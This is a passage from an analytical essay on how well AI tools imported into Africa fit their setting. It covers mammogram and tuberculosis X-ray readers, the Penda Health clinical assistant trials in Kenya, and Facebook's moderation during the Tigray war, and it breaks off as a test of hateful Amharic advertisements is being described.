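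Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 women with a test that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 1% of the women have cancer, the test flags 1,080 women, 90 of whom have it, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 8.3%. If only 0.2% have cancer, the test flags 1,016 women, 18 of whom have it, and the PPV falls to about 1.8%. The clinic calls back almost as many women in the second case, but it examines about 56 for each cancer it finds, compared with 12 in the first.

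The clinic can require a higher score before it calls anyone back. That raises the PPV, but the test then misses more of the 20 cancers. No threshold makes the test as useful as it was where the disease was five times as common.

In real screening, normally only a small share of flagged examinations show disease. *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (2025) evaluates an AI reader from the South Korean company Lunit on 163,449 screening examinations at Emory University in Atlanta. Tomosynthesis is a form of mammography that takes X-rays from several angles. About 0.8% of the examinations showed cancer. The software flagged 73% of those, but only 8% of all the examinations it flagged showed cancer.

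### AI mammogram readers on African patients

Few researchers have tested AI mammogram readers on African women, and most published tests took place in hospitals, among women far more likely to have cancer than the general public.

Mansour, Soliman and colleagues (2022), in *Strengths and challenges of the artificial intelligence*, tested another Lunit product on the mammograms of 3,300 women with dense breasts in Egypt. Lunit had trained it on more than 200,000 cases from South Korea, the United States and Britain, according to *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*. It flagged 88% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the other mammograms. This is impressive because dense breasts are the hardest to read and its training data included no African patients.

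Two problems weaken this result. Mansour and colleagues relied partly on a low score from the software itself to confirm that a mammogram was normal, which makes the software's specificity look better. Their conclusion that AI notably reduced misdiagnosis is also true only of false alarms. The software, which had only the mammogram, raised 162 false alarms and missed 254 cancers, while radiologists who also had an ultrasound scan raised 530 and missed 28. A hospital would have reason to prefer the software on its own only if it could do very few biopsies.

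African researchers have also built their own AI tools for reading scans. *Hybrid Cross-Modal Attention Network for Early Breast Cancer Detection* (Nrea, Gebremichael and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed mainly at Mekelle University in Ethiopia. It combines the mammogram with facts about the patient, such as her age, her family history and whether she has a lump. The researchers trained and tested it on data from 1,024 women at four Ethiopian hospitals and reported 97.8% accuracy.

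Half of those women had cancer, and 51% had a lump that a doctor could feel. Only 38 of the 512 women with cancer had come without symptoms. Although the title refers to early detection, the study mostly measures how well the model sorts women who already have a reason to be at the hospital, and it gives little evidence of how the model would do on healthy women. Such sorting is useful, and arguably closer to what Black and Richmond recommend than screening is.

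Differences in the share of patients with cancer explain much of the gap between these studies and the one from Atlanta. The last column below gives the formula's result for each study's sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 0.2%.

| Study | Share with cancer | PPV in the study | PPV at 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model* (United States) | 0.8% | 8% | about 2% |
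| Mansour and colleagues (Egypt) | 33% | 92% | about 5% |
| Nrea and colleagues (Ethiopia) | 50% | 98% | about 10% |

Even the last column probably makes the two African studies look better than they should, because tumours in women without symptoms tend to be smaller and harder to see.

The Ethiopian model is also relevant to whether Western tools obstruct local products. Its developers started from a network already trained on everyday photographs, then trained it on 1,380 mammogram images from an American collection and 116 from a Portuguese one before turning to their own patients. When they left out this preparation, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 94.1%. Foreign material helped a local product in this case, but the developers had little choice about where to get it. *Mammography datasets and artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection* (Mohideen, Prakash and Priyadharshini, 2026)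 compares ten major collections of mammograms, none of them from Africa. The developers of MAMMOAI, a Kenyan system, trained it mainly on images from Saudi Arabia. Piso and colleagues report that it reached 98% accuracy on normal mammograms, the most common kind, but did much worse on the rarer categories, which include the cancers.

Better evidence comes from a randomised trial of 105,915 women in Sweden, which Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. In one group, AI sorted the mammograms by risk before radiologists read them, while in the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The AI group had 16% fewer invasive cancers found between screenings. That result does not necessarily apply to Addis Ababa, because Sweden invites women to regular screening and treats the cancers it finds.

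Japanese radiologists also check whether imported AI systems work for their patients. Makita, Murakami and colleagues (2026) tested one on 338 Japanese patients in *Evaluation of the Applicability of an Overseas-Trained Artificial Intelligence System*. Rich countries normally check foreign medical tools locally in this way, but such checks are mostly missing in Africa.

### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

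Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis has a much stronger record. Tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that usually affects the lungs, is common in much of Africa and Asia and rare in western Europe, so companies developed these products largely for poorer countries. African clinics therefore differ less from the settings the software was designed for.

In 2021 the WHO reviewed three products: CAD4TB from Delft Imaging in the Netherlands, qXR from Qure.ai in India, and INSIGHT CXR from Lunit, which also makes the mammogram reader in Egypt. Only CAD4TB is Western-built. The WHO said health programmes could use such software in place of a human reader for people aged 15 and over, but it made the recommendation conditional and rated the evidence as weak.

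Developers train a neural network on many chest X-rays with known diagnoses or radiologists' labels. Given a new X-ray, the network detects patterns such as cavities and cloudy patches and combines them into one score, often between 0 and 100. A higher score means that the lungs look more like those of people with tuberculosis. The score is not the percentage chance that the patient has the disease, because that chance also depends on how common tuberculosis is locally.

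The health programme then chooses a threshold for the software's score. People who score above it give a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for the bacterium to determine who gets treatment. A higher threshold saves money on tests, but the programme finds fewer cases and sends some infectious people home.

This second step makes a low PPV more acceptable. The WHO's minimum target for a test of this kind is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If 1% of the people X-rayed have tuberculosis, a product that just meets the target has a PPV of about 3%, which is lower than that of the mammogram reader in Atlanta. But a false alarm for tuberculosis leads to a laboratory test and some worry, whereas one for breast cancer can lead to a biopsy. Patients correctly flagged for tuberculosis are also usually cured, while those correctly flagged for breast cancer may be sent to a hospital without radiotherapy.

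The best threshold depends on the place and the people. *An independent, multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison of automated chest x-ray algorithms* (Worodria and colleagues, 2024) tested five products on 3,927 adults who had coughed for at least two weeks, from clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam. With thresholds that caught 90% of cases across the whole group, specificity ranged from 64.8% for the weakest product to 73.8% for CAD4TB. Qure.ai's and Lunit's products also passed 70%. Results differed between countries. With a separate threshold for each country, at least one product met or came close to the target in every one.

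*Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis in rural South Africa* (Fehr et al., 2021) describes how one programme chose its threshold. The programme used CAD4TB in a mobile health survey and, after a pilot phase, chose a low threshold of 25 out of 100 to miss as few cases as possible. It found 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis among 9,914. Of the 99, 78 had no symptoms, so a clinic that tested only people who felt ill would have missed them. A radiologist had judged 19 of the 99 X-rays to be normal.

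They also ran a newer version of CAD4TB on the same images. The older version caught as many cases as the radiologist but raised more false alarms, while the newer one matched the radiologist on both measures. A programme that has chosen a threshold may therefore have to choose a new one when the company updates its software. This is a small example of the dependence on foreign suppliers that Birhane warns about.

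The WHO advises each programme to set its own threshold, and published a toolkit for this in 2021. A programme first X-rays a sample of the people it intends to screen and gives them all the laboratory test, whatever their score. It then works out how many cases it would catch at each possible threshold and how many tests it would have to pay for. The choice is partly about money, and a health ministry is better placed to make it than a company in Mumbai or the Netherlands.

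*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough in Malawi* (MacPherson et al., 2021) reports a benefit to patients in a randomised trial of 1,462 adults with a cough at a clinic in Malawi. Among those who needed tuberculosis treatment, the median wait for it was 11 days with ordinary care, 6 days when the clinic also offered HIV testing, and 1 day when it offered HIV testing and a computer-read X-ray. Few participants had tuberculosis, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, a quicker start to treatment is the kind of benefit Birhane asks sellers to prove, and it counts against the claim that such tools are irrelevant in Africa.

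The evidence that foreign tools have obstructed African ones is weaker. Worodria and colleagues compared five products, all made by companies in the Netherlands, South Korea, India and Vietnam. The absence of African products from that comparison does not by itself show that these companies kept African competitors out.

### What a new threshold can repair

Recalibration means adjusting how people interpret a model's scores without changing the model. It works when the model still ranks the sick above the healthy but gives everyone higher or lower scores than before, perhaps because a hospital uses a different X-ray machine. Scores can shift within one country. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tried Google's mammogram reader at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, after a study of 115,973 past mammograms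 from the same service. The data at the new sites differed enough from the earlier data that the score threshold needed resetting.

When the sick and the healthy get similar scores, changing the threshold only trades missed cases for false alarms. Worodria and colleagues found this problem in two groups of patients. The products missed more cases among people with HIV, whose weakened immune systems can leave fewer of the usual signs of tuberculosis on an X-ray. They gave more false alarms for people who had recovered from tuberculosis, probably because old scars resemble active disease. Even with a separate threshold for each group, the products did not reach the target in either. However, Fehr and colleagues found that HIV made no difference to CAD4TB's performance in their survey. They had X-rayed a general population rather than people ill enough to visit a clinic, which may explain the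 disagreement. In a country where many tuberculosis patients also have HIV, a health ministry would want to settle the question before relying on the software.

Breast AI, an ultrasound system for women with breast lumps, has the same weakness, although it was developed in South Africa. Its developers trained it on more than 40,000 confirmed cases, and an earlier evaluation reported 97.6% accuracy. Malherbe, Malherbe and Roodt (2025), in *AI-enabled POCUS for breast cancer risk stratification in a resource-limited tertiary clinic*, then tested it on 159 patients at Groote Schuur Hospital in Cape Town. It missed 22 of 67 cancers and classified 74% of all patients correctly. They had chosen the threshold that worked best for these patients, so recalibration would add little. The system needs better images or more training. The results also show that a model can lose much of its accuracy between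 a developer's test set and a busy hospital in the same country.

Recalibration is also limited in practice by the number of confirmed cases needed to choose a sensible threshold. Fehr and colleagues had to screen almost 10,000 people to find 99 with tuberculosis. Where 0.2% of women have breast cancer, finding 100 cases would take about 50,000 mammograms, with enough follow-up to establish which women had the disease. Few African countries could do this to recalibrate an AI tool that reads mammograms, and those that could would already have most of what a screening programme needs.

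## An AI assistant for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, a social enterprise, runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, with more than 1,000 visits a day. Since February 2024 its clinicians have been able to get a second opinion from AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model. AI Consult comes closer than most tools to meeting Birhane's demand for evidence of benefit, because researchers have tested it on patients in a randomised trial.

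Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship and diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor. AI Consult checks the officer's work using GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI in the United States. It runs within an electronic record system from Easy Clinic, a company in Kolkata, India. AI Consult is still a local product, because Penda wrote the model's instructions and worked out with Easy Clinic when the checks should run and how the advice should appear on the screen.

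### The first version

At first, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar, which is a weakness because it is meant to catch mistakes they are unaware of.

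In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used this version. They found a safety concern in the clinician's first notes in 37% of visits, most often about the choice of medicine. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but in 115 visits (7.8%) it included something potentially harmful. Clinicians adopted the potentially harmful advice, fully or partly, in 67 of those. In 118 visits, the model's advice reduced a risk in the clinician's notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the potentially harmful advice.

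Some of the model's mistakes happened because it lacked local context. Penda's clinicians write "FGC" for "fair general condition", but the model interpreted it as female genital circumcision. It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although healthy people have lower readings in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 metres above sea level. The oxygen error is an example of dataset shift in the link between input and outcome, because the same reading can be normal at one altitude and abnormal at another.

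### What happens during a visit

Penda introduced a second version in January 2025, which checks every visit automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works and includes its full instructions.

The clinician fills in boxes for the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. When she moves on from a box, the record system sends OpenAI's servers everything she has entered so far, except the patient's name and other identifiers, along with instructions written for that stage of the visit. The treatment instructions, for example, tell the model to check whether the medicines are safe, whether they suit the diagnosis and whether anything essential is missing. Each check is a new conversation, so the model has only the record to go on and cannot use anything the clinician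 noticed but did not write down.

The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for serious concerns, opens a window that she must acknowledge before she can continue. She can then change her decision, which sets off another check, or leave it unchanged. The model cannot prescribe a drug or order a test.

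In one visit, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old but left out anaemia, which a blood test had shown. After a red alert about the omission, the clinician added iron-deficiency anaemia. The alert did not mention that a test for streptococcus, the usual bacterial cause of tonsillitis, had come back negative, and the bacterial tonsillitis diagnosis stayed in the record.

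### Fitting the tool to the clinics

Penda adapted the model mostly by writing instructions in plain English, without retraining it. The instructions describe the setting as a Nairobi clinic staffed by clinical officers and refer the model to the Kenyan health ministry's guidelines. They list the first-choice drugs for urinary infections in Kenya and rule out a common alternative because doctors there use it in managing tuberculosis. They also specify that Zefcolin is a cough syrup, although its name suggests a cephalosporin antibiotic. The model is not to flag the absence of tests that only a hospital could do. It is also to "consider local epidemiology without over-indexing on tropical diseases", presumably because a model told that it is in Africa may suggest malaria too often.

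Penda also changed when the check ran and how many alerts it produced. It first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early tests also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting them all would have changed the clinicians' work too much, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), Penda also had to fix alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which its clinics do not routinely take.

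The clinics also had to adapt to the tool. Some clinicians usually wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines, too late for an alert to help, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. Penda also began telling clinicians how often their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, compared with their colleagues' visits. The share of such visits had been between 35% and 40%, about the same as among clinicians who could not see the alerts, and it fell to 20% after the coaching began.

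Even then, clinicians wanted the assistant to fit their work better. Some asked for current Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks, and for advice limited to drugs they could get. One complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting too much to keep tablets down.

### The 2025 study

The coaching was part of a study that ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose about half of the clinicians at each clinic to have AI Consult, so 57 had the tool and 49 did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups add up to 39,579, so the reported total is probably wrong.

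A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. In the main period, after the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The panel found diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% of visits without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%, respectively.

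Random assignment and blind rating make this a fairly strong design, but the physicians could judge only what was in the record. A clinician who gave the same care but wrote it up more fully could get a better rating, and by the end of the study a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. When two physicians rated the same visit, they also agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

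Patients reported similar outcomes with and without the tool. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinicians used the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. Chance could easily explain the gap, and only about 40% of patients answered. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16 minutes instead of 13.

Penda found no case in which the tool's advice had injured anyone, but it found two deaths that the advice might have prevented. One patient was an adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The system logged the model's red alerts but did not show them. The other was an infant whose clinician had the tool, but the visit was in the first weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen.

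OpenAI paid for this study of its own model, advised on the tool, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. The results drew wide attention, and in March 2026 the Nairobi surgeon Nicholas Okumu warned against "premature celebration". He wrote in *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (Okumu, 2026) that potential is lost when the announcement comes before the evidence is complete.

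### The randomised trial

The best evidence on patients' health comes from *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

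The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing which clinical officers had used the tool.

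Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure (failures divided by non-failures) were therefore about 1.08 times as high with the tool as without it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the tool.

The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups had different mixes of clinics. An example with made-up numbers shows how:

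| | Treatment failures with the tool | Treatment failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic and worse overall, because most of its patients are at the clinic where treatment fails more often.

Something similar probably happened in the trial, though Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool's group and 9% of those in the other group. For the Pipeline clinic, the figures were 2% and 13%. If treatment failed more often at Zimmerman for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers, so one busy officer with many failures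 affects the result less than in the raw totals.

The adjusted ratio is therefore the better guide, but it does not show that the tool works. It is compatible with a range from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker evidence than if the clinics had been analysed separately.

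### Better notes and ignored alerts

The tool improved the records. The Kenyan panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. Some of the improvement may come from the model's own writing, since officers could copy its suggestions into the record.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%, and neutral in the rest. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the panel thought the officer was not justified in how far they followed the advice. The tool's effect may therefore depend more on how clinicians respond to alerts than on how often the alerts are right.

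The tool made little difference to most other measures of care. Officers with the tool gave antibiotics to 76% of the patients with a fever whose prescriptions the researchers checked, compared with 79% without it. Treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition did not clearly differ either. The exception was type 2 diabetes, for which officers with the tool classified 50% of the relevant patients as at risk, compared with 54% without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model had identified some of these patients as already diabetic, which would make the lower figure an improvement. The difference could also be due to chance, because they tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. It probably mattered little either way, since only 5% or 6% of the patients at risk in each group had a diabetes test.

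Running the model cost an average of $0.04 per patient. Patients in the tool's group spent about $0.15 less on antibiotics, so the tool may have saved money. But the $0.04 covers only OpenAI's charge for processing text, not the record system, engineers and staff time that made the tool usable.

### What the trial could have missed

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few medical interventions halve a bad outcome, and a tool that only advises clinicians was unlikely to. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The trial can therefore rule out a very large benefit but not a modest one. It was also too small to rule out rare harms, though reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths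 and hospital admissions to the tool.

Fourteen days is also a short time. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told the same reporter about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. A baby with an undetected defect like his could still seem well two weeks later, so the trial might not have counted the missed diagnosis as a failure.

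Several things may have made the tool look less useful than it is. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback, so there was less to improve than in an ordinary public clinic. Officers in the two groups worked side by side and could discuss cases. The trial also began only four days after the 2025 study ended, so some officers in the group without the tool had probably just spent weeks using it. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid mistakes before an alert appeared, and those habits could have lasted into the trial. Finally, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice, whereas the gains in the 2025 study were larger once the coaching had begun.

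The model is also old. OpenAI had more capable models by the time it announced the 2025 results, and has released much stronger ones since. Penda can switch models fairly easily because it never retrained this one. A newer model might catch more errors and give fewer bad alerts. But clinicians disregarded much advice that the panel considered sound, and a better model would not by itself change that. OpenAI said in 2025 that model performance was no longer the limiting factor.

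### Fit and benefit are different questions

The model is the only part of AI Consult that was imported, because Penda developed and tested the product in its own clinics. Birhane's warning about fit applies to the model, and the misread abbreviation and the oxygen reading support it. People who knew the clinics found many such problems and corrected them by adding a few sentences of instruction or changing the software. These fixes take far less work than collecting thousands of X-rays to recalibrate a screening tool, but they are possible only for problems that somebody has noticed.

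This case gives little support to the claim of irrelevance. Penda chose the tool to address a real problem with its quality of care, and clinicians used the first version in nearly half of visits, even though they were free to ignore it. The claim of harm is harder to dismiss, because the model sometimes gave dangerous advice and clinicians sometimes followed it, but neither study found a patient who was worse off as a result. As for obstruction, the imported model made a local product possible, as foreign models have for other African firms, though that product now depends on a company in California for its most important part.

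Still, the lack of a proven gain in patients' health is weak evidence of whether the model fits Kenya. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many patients in primary care have conditions that clear up on their own. Even a clear improvement in clinical reasoning may then produce only a small change in outcomes, in Birmingham as much as in Nairobi. In 2012 Tiffani Bright and colleagues reviewed 148 trials of older decision-support systems, most of them in rich countries, and also found that the systems improved what clinicians did, with little evidence that they improved patients' health.

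The reviews of the model's advice are better evidence on fit. They suggest that the advice nearly always matched Kenyan guidelines, but that the few exceptions were sometimes dangerous. A direct test would compare the Kenyan instructions with a generic set, or check whether the same tool did better in a rich country. Mateen is working to bring AI Consult to health systems around the world, which would provide an opportunity for such a test. The instructions written for Nairobi would be the part that needs adapting there.

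## Facebook's moderation in Ethiopia

Facebook had few people in Ethiopia who could notice and correct its AI's mistakes, unlike Penda Health, whose clinic staff noticed when an American model misread their notes and could correct it. During the war that began in the northern region of Tigray in November 2020, Facebook users called for the killing of other ethnic groups, and the son of one murdered man is now suing the company. His case is probably the most serious allegation of harm against a Western-built AI system in Africa.

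Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in October 2021, designed the software in California and operates it. Contractors employ most of the human reviewers. Those covering much of Africa worked in Nairobi for an outsourcing firm called Sama.

### Ranking works in languages that moderation does not

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A hate-speech classifier gives each post a score, say between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to break the rules. The company then chooses thresholds. It might delete posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.7 and 0.95 to a human reviewer and leave the rest alone. As with the X-ray software, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Users can also report posts to the reviewers, even where there is no classifier.

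A separate ranking system determines how many people see the posts that stay up. It predicts how likely a user is to react to a post in various ways, gives each reaction a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

An early version of Facebook's formula for ranking posts, which The Wall Street Journal described in 2021, gave a like 1 point and a substantial comment 30. Suppose, for illustration, that a user has a 20% chance of liking a wedding photo and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment on it. The photo scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A post accusing a neighbour of treason, with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a substantial comment, scores 0.05 + 1.2 = 1.25 and appears higher in the feed.

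A company can also use a classifier to rank a suspect post lower without deleting it. An 80% cut would reduce the accusation's score from 1.25 to 0.25, below the wedding photo's. If no classifier covers the post's language, the score stays at 1.25.

The ranking system can learn from clicks and comments in any language, because it mostly uses data on who reacted to what. A moderation classifier needs many examples labelled by speakers of the language, and Ethiopia's main languages have little digital text to train on. When Facebook enters a country, ranking is therefore available from the start, but moderation is not available until the company has paid for it. Dataset shift does not describe this well, because ranking worked in Ethiopia much as it did in Ohio, while moderation was missing for some time.

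### Warnings before and during the war

Facebook had early warning of incitement in Ethiopia. After the Oromo singer Hachalu Hundessa was murdered in June 2020, calls for revenge spread on the platform and mobs attacked people, according to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023). The same month, digital rights groups wrote to the company asking it to stop its algorithms from amplifying incitement there. Soon afterwards, Facebook translated its rules into Amharic, the federal government's working language, for the first time.

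The war in Tigray began on 4 November 2020, when Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed ordered an offensive against the forces of the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which governed the region. It lasted two years and may have killed as many as 600,000 civilians. Amnesty found that all sides committed war crimes.

Most of the evidence on Facebook's preparations comes from Frances Haugen, a former employee who disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021. Reuters reported, based on these documents, that in 2020 the company had no hate-speech classifier for Amharic or Oromo, the two most widely spoken languages in Ethiopia. In a 2021 document that Amnesty cites, staff put the country at "dire" risk of violence and rated their own capacity to handle posts inciting violence there at zero out of three. Another employee wrote that the company lacked "human review capacity" for Ethiopia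 before that year's elections. Staff wrote these assessments for colleagues, so they are harder to dismiss than an outsider's complaint.

The documents on ranking are less conclusive. One concerns "soft actions", Facebook's term for measures that stop short of deleting a post. It reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to apply them broadly, and adds, "We wouldn't launch if there were material trade-offs with MSI". MSI, or "meaningful social interactions", is the engagement measure around which Facebook rebuilt its feed from December 2017. In *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) takes this to mean that Facebook chose soft actions over deletion to protect engagement. The words Amnesty quotes suggest instead that concern for engagement limited the soft actions too. But the same document lists Ethiopia among the at-risk countries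 where Facebook would try soft actions temporarily, so it does not show that Facebook withheld them there.

Some hateful content stayed up for reasons other than a language gap. In July 2021, Abiy called the Tigrayan forces "weeds" and a "cancer" in a Facebook post that any Amharic speaker could have translated. Users shared it more than 8,000 times, and it was still up in October 2023. Meta has said it does not want to judge whether politicians' speech is appropriate, though it makes an exception for speech that could incite violence.

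Meta says it has invested heavily in moderation in Ethiopia. It calls the country one of its highest priorities, although fewer than 10% of Ethiopians use Facebook, and says it has staff who can review posts in Amharic, Oromo, Somali and Tigrinya. About three-quarters of Ethiopians gave one of these as their mother tongue in the 2007 census, so Amnesty's objection that Ethiopians speak 85 languages exaggerates the gap. The number of reviewers is more worrying. Foxglove, a British legal group that supports the lawsuit, says there were about 25 for the whole country in late 2021, and that they covered only three languages.

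In November 2021 Meta said that it had acted on more than 92,000 pieces of hate speech in Ethiopia in six months, and that it had found about 98% of them before anyone reported them. By then it had classifiers for Amharic and Oromo. The 98% is a share of the posts Meta acted on, so it leaves out the ones it missed. If the software finds 98 hateful posts and reviewers act on two more that users reported, the rate is 98% whether the platform held 100 such posts or 10,000, and it would be 100% if the reviewers ignored every report.

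### The killing of Meareg Amare

Meareg Amare was a Tigrayan chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, in the Amhara region south of Tigray. In October 2021 a Facebook post gave his name, photograph and workplace and falsely linked him to the TPLF. In *Facebook Posts ‘Led To My Dad’s Murder’* (Goldberg, 2026), his son Abrham says that the posts also gave the professor's home address, and that one the next day urged readers to "drink his blood". According to Gathimba, other users called him a snake, and some urged people to act quickly, complaining that the posts would only warn him.

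Abrham says he repeatedly reported the posts through Facebook's reporting tool and got no answer. On 3 November, about three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed his father home and shot him dead. An article on allAfrica by a group involved in the suit says the men wore special forces uniforms. Eight days after the killing, by Abrham's account, Facebook wrote to him that the posts violated its standards.

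If that is right, the rules were adequate and a reviewer could apply them, but the review came far too late. A shortage of staff is therefore the best-supported part of the explanation. Once Abrham had reported the posts, Facebook needed a person who could read them, whether or not it had a classifier. An Ethiopian law passed in 2020 required platforms to act on hate speech within 24 hours of a notification. But more staff alone may not have been enough. Meta's "trusted partners" are local groups with a special channel for reporting dangerous posts, and one recalled Facebook employees replying that they were not "arbiters of truth".

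It is less clear what a better classifier would have caught. A threat to drink someone's blood should be easy to flag, but a post that gives a man's workplace and says he supports the rebels contains no slur and reads like news. Whether it endangers him depends on where he lives and who reads it. A trusted partner whom Amnesty calls Gelila said people on the ground know "what things trigger what", while the company's standards were far from what was happening there.

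It is hardest to establish what part ranking played in this killing. The claimants say that Facebook's algorithms made the posts go viral, but posts also spread because a page has many followers or because people share them on purpose. Separating these causes would require Meta's records of how each post reached its viewers, which Amnesty did not have. Amnesty interviewed nine experts and six people who were targets of abuse or otherwise affected, and read leaked documents about how ranking works in general. This is good evidence that Facebook's ranking tends to favour inflammatory posts, but it does not show how many people saw these two posts because of ranking.

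The link between the posts and the killers also needs proof. Abrham says that the perpetrators quoted what they had read on Facebook to justify themselves. If a court accepts this, it will be far stronger evidence than the fact that the killing followed the posts. But Tigrayans in Bahir Dar were in danger without Facebook too. A woman told Amnesty that a group of men stopped her at a bus station there in December 2020. They recognised her as Tigrayan from the name on her identity card, and the police detained her. The professor's colleagues and neighbours presumably also knew that he was Tigrayan. The posts may still have led to his killing by telling strangers where to find him and giving them a reason to go.

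The evidence is even weaker for the war as a whole. A UN commission of experts concluded in 2023 that hate speech, particularly online, had "stoked community tensions". It also found indications that Facebook was slow, short of staff and weak in local languages. But the commission did not try to measure how much of the violence resulted from this, and called for further investigation. Facebook's role within Tigray may have been limited, because the government cut off the internet there a day after the fighting began and soldiers had orders and weapons.

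*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), by the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, found that Facebook contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts were common, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook. This pattern weakened during local internet faults and Facebook outages, which would be hard to explain if the posts only reflected existing hatred. The finding makes a similar effect in Ethiopia more plausible but does not show how large it would be.

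### Fourteen hateful advertisements

The campaign group Global Witness tested the software with Foxglove and the Ethiopian researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen, and describes the method in *‘Now is the time to kill’*. They chose 12 of the worst examples of Amharic hate speech from real Facebook posts, with equal numbers aimed at Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans. Some called for people to be killed or starved. They submitted each one as an advertisement, as text on a plain background, and set a future publication date so that they could withdraw it before anyone saw it.

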